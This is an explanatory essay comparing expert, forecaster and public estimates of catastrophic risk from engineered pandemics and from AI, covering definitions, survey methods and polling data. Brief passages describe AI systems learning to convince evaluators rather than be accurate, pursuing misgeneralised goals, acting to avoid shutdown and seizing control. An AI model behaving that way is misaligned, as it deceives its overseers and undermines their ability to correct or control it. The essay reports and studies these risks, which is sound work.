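# Judging catastrophic risk from synthetic biology and from machine learning

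## Two technologies and what a probability of catastrophe means

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples, unlike older software, which followed rules written by a programmer. Most people encounter both only through products such as medicines and chatbots. Some researchers think that either technology could lead to the deaths of a large share of humanity, and they estimate the probability of this happening. The two worries are superficially similar, and people who argue about one often borrow arguments from the other.

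### The technologies

In a 2018 study for the Department of Defense, the US National Academies noted that synthetic biology still has no definition that everyone accepts. It differs from older genetic engineering mostly in how researchers work. They standardise biological parts with known functions, model a design in software, build a prototype, test it, and use what they learned to begin the cycle again. The committee judged that they do this overwhelmingly for good ends, such as treating disease, cleaning up pollution and raising crop yields. It also chose not to define the field strictly, because a person who wants to do harm won't care which discipline a technique belongs to.

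The AI systems that people worry about most are general-purpose systems built with deep learning, a form of machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and initiated by a group of governments, explains the method. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. When the network gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can write prose or code, and developers then train it further by rewarding the outputs they prefer. No one specifies how the finished system should behave in each case, and developers cannot fully predict what it will do. Many systems now work as agents. They have a memory and tools such as a web browser, and they plan and carry out tasks over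 many steps with little supervision.

### Routes to mass death

Writers on biological risk usually describe an accident or an attack. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a laboratory that engineers a dangerous pathogen for research and lets it escape, and a state or another group that releases one deliberately. Either would cause an engineered pandemic, meaning one from a pathogen that people have modified or built. Worries about accidents centre on gain-of-function research, which involves experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

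*The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (Holm 2017) sets out the standard argument for worrying about misuse, meaning the use of a technology to cause harm intentionally. The argument is that some people want mass destruction, a pathogen is one means to it, and the new technology makes such a pathogen easier and cheaper to produce and the work easier to hide, so someone will probably use it that way. Holm, a sceptic, accepts that the people and the means exist, but doubts that the rest of the argument shows such use to be probable. The only verified biological attacks by terrorists seeking mass casualties, carried out by a Japanese cult in 1993, failed so completely that the police learned of them only two years later, while investigating the cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo metro. The National Academies committee declined to estimate the likelihood of an attack because it had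 studied what the technology makes possible and had no intelligence on who might want to use it.

People could also misuse AI, for example by using a capable system to attack computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. In the second case, both technologies would contribute to the same disaster. Another risk from AI is misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Synthetic biology has no equivalent, because a virus has no goals. Misalignment can happen when developers reward a poor measure of what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. Misalignment can also happen when a system learns the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the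 coin, the agent walked past it to the old spot.

Loss of control is an outcome, and misalignment is one of its possible causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine human control, have a tendency to do so, and be deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A misaligned chatbot with no access to anything important meets at most two of these conditions. A well-aligned system could still help end human control if its owner told it to. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

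Ordinary accidents can also cause an AI disaster. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses a scheme with four causes: malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems, failures inside the organisations that build AI (such as a leak or theft), and AI that its makers cannot control. A single disaster could easily involve more than one of these.

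### Where the line falls

Suppose that an engineered pandemic kills 5% of humanity, or over 400 million people, in two years. Most people would readily call that a catastrophe. The influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, according to EA Global's *Pandemic pathogens* (2018), when the world population was somewhat under two billion. As a share of the population, the engineered pandemic's death toll would be near the top of that range.

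By the definition that forecasters commonly use, it isn't one. A catastrophe in their sense kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction, for a forecasting question, also needs a line that someone could check, and the usual one is a population below 5,000. Both definitions come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) estimated several global risks. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the groups' median probabilities that an engineered pathogen crosses each line by 2100:

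| Threshold | Does the 5% pandemic count? | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | Yes | 4% | 10.25% |
| At least 10% dies within five years | No | 0.8% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | No | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figure falls by a factor of 400 from the top row to the bottom, which is consistent because each row covers a different outcome. The question "What is the risk from engineered pathogens?" has no answer until someone picks a row. The choice also affects how much the two groups seem to disagree, from a factor of about two and a half in the 1% row to a factor of a hundred in the extinction row. The lower rows call for some caution, because part of the drop may come from a change of setting and people. The organisers feared an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information, so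 they kept those questions out of the main tournament and asked them in a separate survey without discussion or written reasons. Only seven biorisk experts completed its final round.

Existential catastrophe is defined as extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, rather than by a death toll. The 5% pandemic would qualify only if it set off something worse, such as a war or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. An existential catastrophe could also, in principle, happen with few deaths. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents were asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the second half of that phrase would include a world where people live on under machines they can never overrule.

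People use these terms loosely. Holm uses "existential risk" only for extinction. In discussions of AI, people often give a p(doom), their probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the probability of different outcomes.

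### A number for something that has never happened

None of these figures is a measured frequency. Each is a subjective probability: a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to give it content is to imagine a prize. A forecaster who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% should not care whether the prize depends on the catastrophe or on drawing one of three red balls from an urn of a hundred. (It helps to ignore the difficulty of collecting.)

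A degree of belief can still be a bad one. It should be consistent with the person's other beliefs, so nobody should rate extinction by a pathogen as more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity by one. Over many forecasts, it should also match how often events happen, so about three in a hundred of the events a good forecaster rates at 3% should occur. Weather forecasts are trustworthy because they can be checked this way, but that check is mostly missing for catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and there are few good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can forecast rare or unprecedented events.

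In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on both papers, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) why numbers are still worth stating. He granted that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities well, so the figures may be too high or too low. But he argued that people who debate policy already assume the risks are above zero and large enough to matter, and rarely state their assumptions, so a stated number at least lets others see where they disagree.

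People often start estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Natural pandemics have a base rate, and most XPT teams put the chance that a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. If the yearly chance p stays constant, the chance of at least one such event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 21% to 24% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The forecasters then lowered their estimates considerably, to medians of 3.63% (superforecasters) and 8.14% (biorisk experts), mostly because of modern medicine. They also argued about which centuries to count and how far to trust the records.

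The base rate for deliberate attacks is less reliable. Forecasters disagreed about whether to count attempted or suspected uses. Most counted only events that would have met the question's terms, which left zero for most of the bioweapon questions. But a record of zero doesn't justify a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by putting the chance for next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without the event. For a disaster caused by AI, counting from the field's founding in 1956 gives 70 years without one and a chance of about 1.4% for next year, while counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives four years and about 17%. Neither figure is credible, because with no past cases and no agreed period, the result depends mostly on the choice of starting date.

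A causal model breaks the event into steps and assigns a probability to each. The three conditions for loss of control form a small causal model. If each has a probability of one half, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of all three is 12.5%. If each has a probability of one tenth, it is 0.1%. Models of this kind show where people disagree. In the XPT, some forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus, and others about whether anyone would use it successfully. The total can be too low because a model covers only the routes its maker thought of, or too high because it leaves out whatever would interrupt the chain. Holm raises the second problem for bioterrorism, arguing that a smaller attack would probably come first and that governments would then clamp down hard.

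Expert judgement fills what is left, which is usually a lot. Experts may know things that no model includes. But it matters who counts as an expert. The XPT recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating its biorisk experts as typical of their profession. People can also trust a single expert's number more than the reasoning behind it justifies. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over about a century, and *Exaggerating the risks part 13* objects that he does not provide enough support for this estimate. The objection means that readers have little to go on except trust in Ord, though it doesn't show that the true risk is lower.

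### The middle answer and the average answer

The median and the mean are two ways to summarize many people's probability estimates. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. Kauk reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a newspaper could accurately report the result as either one in twenty or about one in six.

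The invented answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% reproduce the gap exactly, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Raising the last answer to 93% lifts the mean to 22.2% but leaves the median at 5%. When most answers lie near zero, a few very high ones can pull the mean up, and no answer can be low enough to offset them. The middle 90% of the real answers ran from 0% to 70%. The same thing happens with dates. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s, experts named the year by which they saw an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median was 2040 and the mean 2081, because respondents could pick years thousands of years ahead but none in the past. The gap shrinks when answers are close together. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 AI language models and got a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%.

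Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes the typical respondent, and one person who misread the question or wanted to make a point can barely shift it. The mean is the better guide to expected harm, since much of the harm lies in the rare terrible cases. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a forecast of monkeypox infections on the prediction site Metaculus. The median was about 250,000, but the forecasters also gave a 10% chance to nearly five million or more, and the mean was 1.7 million. A health service that planned for the median would have ignored most of the expected cases. For a panel of experts, though, the mean has the drawback of treating each respondent as equally likely to be right, including the one who wrote 99%.

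### Two dismissals

People reject estimates like these for two different reasons. Some say nobody can picture a path from here to the disaster, so there is nothing to estimate. Others accept that a path exists but think it is too unlikely to matter. An asteroid strike, for example, is easy to picture, but almost nobody expects one this century. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes something close to the first objection: many people find it implausible that a superintelligent machine would turn on humanity, so they dismiss the whole risk, including the danger from humans who would use such a machine. Holm is closer to the second, calling it "possible, but not very likely" that bioterrorism becomes a catastrophic threat before any lesser attack has put governments on guard. A concrete scenario can answer the first objection, but answering the second takes a probability and a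 view of how much is at stake.

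## What experts and forecasters have estimated

Three sources give probabilities for both an engineered pandemic and an AI disaster. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports guesses from people at a conference in Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave a personal estimate for each risk. Superforecasters and experts made forecasts for the XPT in 2022. The group figures below are medians.

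| Who, and when | Outcome | Horizon | Engineered pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | At least 1 million dead | Before 2100 | 30% | 10% |
| Conference participants, 2008 | At least 1 billion dead | Before 2100 | 10% | 5% |
| Conference participants, 2008 | Human extinction | Before 2100 | 2% | 5% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 |
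| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 0.8% | 2.13% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | By 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 3% | 12% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | By 2100 | 1% | 3% |

In the expert rows, the two columns come from different people: seven biorisk experts for pandemics and about thirty AI experts for AI.

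For the worst outcomes, the conference participants rated the risk from AI two and a half times as high as the risk from engineered pandemics, and Ord and the XPT experts rated it three times as high. Superforecasters rated it 38 times as high, because they gave pathogens almost no chance of killing everyone. The agreement on a factor of about three is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Ord worked at the Oxford institute that ran the 2008 survey, and the XPT recruited partly through organisations that study existential risk, where many people have probably read *The Precipice*. In 2020, the forum writer MichaelA warned in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that later estimates close to Ord's might support them, or might only show that people had anchored on them.

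### The conference and the book

Sandberg and Bostrom handed out an informal questionnaire at a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk in July 2008. They asked for best guesses of the chance that the single biggest engineered pandemic before 2100 would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. They also asked for the same three estimates for "superintelligent AI", which excluded disasters caused by less capable systems.

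The respondents thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. Their estimate for AI falls from 10% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion, then stays at 5% for extinction. They may have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, although some blanks may have meant zero, which would make the medians too high. They did not report how many people answered. The respondents were attending a four-day conference on global catastrophe, so they probably took the subject more seriously than most of their colleagues did.

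Ord's figures cover all existential catastrophes, including extinction. In the book, Ord warns that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk would then range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for engineered pandemics and from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 for AI, so the ranges overlap. MichaelA thought a factor of three showed surprising confidence for this topic.

MichaelA also could not tell what Ord's "unaligned AI" includes. It clearly covers a system that pursues its own goals and seizes power, but it may or may not cover one that follows a malicious owner's orders, or one that has good goals but makes a terrible mistake. Ord mentions misuse and a slow handover of power to machines as "other threats", but doesn't say whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them. If it doesn't, his total for AI would be higher.

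In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the estimates had moved far. On pandemics, researchers had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years. But gain-of-function research continued much as before, and language models might enable more people to make a pathogen. On AI, the new systems had been trained on vast amounts of human writing, so the difficulty was now getting them to act on human values rather than teaching them what those values are. They were also not inherently agents, which Ord counted as a big change from the danger described in his book *The Precipice*. Developers have since turned many of them into agents, so this change is now less reassuring.

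Some critics, including Fodor in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, think both numbers are far too high. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's AI results with the organisers, lists Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.0005% by 2120. That is 20,000 times lower than Ord's, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same outcome.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, sought people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then grouped them into teams, where they could read each other's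 forecasts, argue and revise their own. Each team wrote up the best case for its median forecast, the cases for higher and lower forecasts, and any disagreements it could not resolve. The tournament also offered prizes for good written reasons.

It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy when the answer won't be known until 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Someone who believed that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe might predict 2% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. The organisers could check those predictions as soon as the tournament ended, and the closest ones earned the highest scores. The hope is that people who can predict what thoughtful people will conclude also understand the question better. Hadshar reports evidence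 that good reciprocal scorers do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

In both groups, better reciprocal scorers gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This is a weak reason to favour the lower numbers, because that top fifth consisted of five people. The superforecasters also scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

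### What the two groups disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined. The median superforecaster estimated 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI mostly over whether it would cause a catastrophe, and about engineered pathogens more over whether a catastrophe would go on to kill almost everyone. Dividing each group's median chance of extinction by its median chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely it thought a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity was to lead to extinction. It is rough because the two medians may belong to different people. For engineered pathogens, the result is one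 in three for the biorisk experts and one in eighty for the superforecasters. For AI, it is one in four for the experts and a little under one in five for the superforecasters. The experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is nearly six times the superforecasters', while the two groups' estimates for a pathogen catastrophe are within a factor of four.

AI experts estimated a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 5% chance by 2050, while superforecasters estimated 0.01% and 0.73%. Many forecasters doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive by then. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world about as much. On that assumption, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised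 theirs from 2% to 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, so these answers deserve more attention now than they did in 2022.

Forecasters who gave low estimates of AI risk argued that killing everyone would be very difficult logistically. They said that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to fight back and to be wary of giving AI control of critical systems. Forecasters who gave high estimates replied that people would hand over control because it was efficient. They listed many weapons that an AI system might use, including engineered pathogens, and pointed out that it might need to succeed only once. They also thought that a system might act first to avoid being shut down, or might use up resources that people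 need to live. The argument about remote places is a decent one against extinction, but it does little to rule out the death of a tenth of humanity, because most people live in places that are easier to reach.

The written arguments about biology concern smaller disasters, because the organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction out of the team discussions. Most teams thought that technology would let more people make dangerous pathogens, and several forecasters thought attack would be easier than defence. Sceptics saw little reason to use pathogens, which are hard to aim, expensive to develop and have a poor record as weapons, when states can already kill people with bullets and bombs. Others answered that indiscriminate harm might suit a country that wants a deterrent and has no nuclear weapons, or a group that wants everyone dead.

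The biorisk experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. By 2050 they expected 3.4 biological attacks that each kill more than 1,000 people, while superforecasters expected two. For attacks killing more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero and the superforecasters' medians add up to about 0.19, even though the experts gave extinction a hundred times the probability. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes, or that the experts had in mind a route nobody asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The experts may also have expected most of the danger after 2050.

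Participants argued for months, but few changed their minds. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general. Karger and colleagues find it easier to explain why so few people were persuaded if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Consistent with this, strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

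The format and recruiting may have contributed. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. Other commenters cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have worried about existential risk for years. The experts probably know more about AI or pathogens, but many may also have joined their field because they were already worried.

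The two groups agreed more on what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the global risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Asking AI researchers about AI

The research organisation AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning researchers three times by 2023. The 5% median and 16.2% mean come from the 2023 survey, for which AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 of them, about one in seven.

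The researchers answered several versions of the extinction question. The 5% comes from a version about how likely "future AI advances" are to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline and no assumption that human-level AI will exist. In another version, respondents assumed that it will exist and judged how good or bad the outcome would be once machines outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the finding from that version that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction given as the example.

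Several researchers think the AI Impacts survey inflates the answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, says he declined to take part because many questions came from a "doomer" perspective and some required people to assume the existence of machines that may never exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspected that those who replied were more junior or more eager to be heard. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had taken money from funders linked to effective altruism.

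Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether AI researchers think extinction is a real concern, and that the question deserves at least one survey. Her team had contacted more people and added more conferences to address earlier complaints about small samples. In response to the charge of bias, Grace noted that she had written one of the best collections of arguments against the view that AI threatens human extinction. She and her colleagues also checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others, and AI Impacts published a reanalysis and its code in December 2024.

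Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the 38% figure but not to the 5%, which comes from a question without that assumption. Van Erven's complaint applies to both, though the problem it describes could lower or raise an answer. A respondent who cannot think of a mechanism may write zero, while one who imagines dozens may give a higher number. Any question about extinction may make it seem more likely, but the critics did not estimate by how much.

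Estimates can depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered an adapted version of the same question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the wording, answer format and date. AI Impacts had a far broader sample, but the six in seven people who didn't reply could differ from those who did.

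### Why the experts disagree

Individual researchers' estimates differ far more than the group medians do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who gives a 99% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. To find out why, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Field asked how far they agreed with various claims, not what probability they would give.

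The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Respondents with the first view tended to know less about safety research. About 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

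Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. This assumes that learning the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read them. The worried group knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge.

Respondents may also be less divided than the two clusters suggest. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% can object to people who say 50% and still want the problem studied.

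### Panels of 2025 and 2026

A much larger expert panel gave estimates that look far more alarming than the XPT's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks for the next five years. They thought 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic safety measures in place, the experts still put five risks above 10%.

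The AI experts in the XPT had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.35%, and the Delphi study's five-year period ends that same year. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophic", though experts may well also have become more worried as AI improved between the two studies. In the XPT, it meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues defined it as one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. One severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The five risks that stayed above 10% include environmental harm and a combined risk of unemployment and inequality, which makes more sense if many experts were thinking about money rather than mass death.

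The 24 risks also overlap, so their percentages cannot be added up. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and note that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below 10%.

Other groups collect forecasts repeatedly, which should make changes of opinion easier to see. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel running since the summer of 2025. Its eighth round asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI's overall effect on society and when human-level AI would arrive. On Metaculus, where anyone can make forecasts, the mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March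 2026. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

### The missing biologists

The expert estimates for engineered pandemics come from far fewer people. Of the 14 biorisk experts who began the XPT, Williams counts six who worked in health security, one in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering. The others worked in technology policy, computational biology or infectious disease forecasting. The group's forecasts therefore mostly reflect the views of people who study or try to prevent outbreaks, whereas the AI Impacts survey went to people whose own research might cause the disaster.

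It is hard to guess whether a large poll of synthetic biologists would raise or lower the estimates. Synthetic biologists know from lab work how often experiments fail, so they might think a devastating pathogen is harder to make than policy researchers assume. They might also play down a danger that could bring new restrictions on their work, though AI researchers have the same incentive and still gave a median estimate of 5%.

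Estimates of the probability of the worst biological outcomes vary widely. Those that Williams compares range from 0.01%, in a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong, to Ord's 3.3%, though they cover slightly different outcomes and dates. *Exaggerating the risks part 13* says that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and argues that even these lower figures lack credible support.

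## What the public thinks, and how it hears expert figures

Expert panels rate AI as a bigger human extinction risk than engineered pandemics, but Americans who choose from a list of causes put pandemics ahead of AI. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 adult US citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55% picked nuclear war, 26% a pandemic and 16% "robots / artificial intelligence". YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) reports that when another 1,101 citizens answered the same question six weeks later, 12% picked AI, which put it behind volcanoes and a religious apocalypse, though the drop could be sampling error. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, cites 17% for AI in 2023, so AI did not rise in the ranking even though the technology improved greatly.

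The option on the list is worded only as "a pandemic", and many people who tick it may have a natural one in mind. The public and the experts are therefore answering slightly different questions about biology.

### Worry and likelihood

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely each of nine possible causes of extinction was and how concerned they were about it. 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), a radio station's summary, includes the poll's full likelihood list. The table lists five of the causes alongside the 2025 rankings.

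| Cause | At least somewhat concerned, 2023 | At least somewhat likely, 2023 | Among the three likeliest, August 2025 | Among the three likeliest, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 70% | 55% | 51% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% | 26% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% | 34% | 35% |
| AI | 46% | 44% | 16% | 12% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 50% | 22% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern and seventh by likelihood. Asteroids and "an act of God" ranked below it on concern but above it on likelihood. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely, but only 42% worried about it. People can consistently think a cause is likely without worrying about it, for example if they expect an asteroid to wipe out humanity in fifty million years.

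"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A person may be very concerned about extinction from AI because it seems probable, or because it would be terrible. The answers aren't fully consistent either. Only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific scenario more probable than the broader event that includes it.

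The level of worry about AI doesn't seem to depend on how YouGov arranged the questions. An earlier poll of 20,810 adults had asked about machines overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development before it asked about extinction. Critics said this primed people. For the later poll, YouGov changed the order, added the other eight causes and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned.

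Since then worry has fallen and risen again. A YouGov (2023) poll put it at 43% in November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

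The ranking question gives the opposite political order. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats put AI among the three most likely causes. Democrats had fewer picks left for AI because 56% of them chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. A person may therefore rank AI low because other things worry them more, so the ranking is a poor measure of how worried they are about AI.

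Rankings also follow the news, though not reliably. YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause of human extinction* reports that 27% of people in Britain named a pandemic as a likely cause in 2016. In January 2022, after nearly two years of Covid, YouGov found that 30% did. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the share naming nuclear war rose from 43% to 61%. Perhaps Covid showed people that humanity can survive a pandemic, while the invasion reminded them of a nuclear threat they had half forgotten.

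People can want governments to prepare for a threat even when they rank it low as a cause of extinction. YouGov reported in 2022 that only 16% of Britons thought the death of the bees a likely cause of extinction, but 72% wanted the country to prepare for it. The share of people who wanted a government plan had changed more since 2016 for robots and AI than for any other threat on the list.

### Asking for a probability

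Many people call an AI disaster likely when pollsters ask about it directly. In October 2025, Yahoo News and YouGov polled 1,770 American adults. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A month earlier, 12% had put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. Both results could be accurate, since a person can think AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity but that three other causes are more likely.

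"Somewhat likely" is vague, however. Android Central reports that 61% of respondents in the same Yahoo poll thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 14% must therefore have said both that AI would probably destroy humanity and that it would probably never surpass human intelligence. Some may have been thinking of AI as a weapon used by humans. Others were probably agreeing with whatever sounded possible.

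A different question drew about half as much agreement. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Most of the voters who expected extinction therefore didn't name AI as a top issue.

Rethink Priorities cites earlier work in which Americans estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was about 15%, well above the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, but the most common answer was about 1%.

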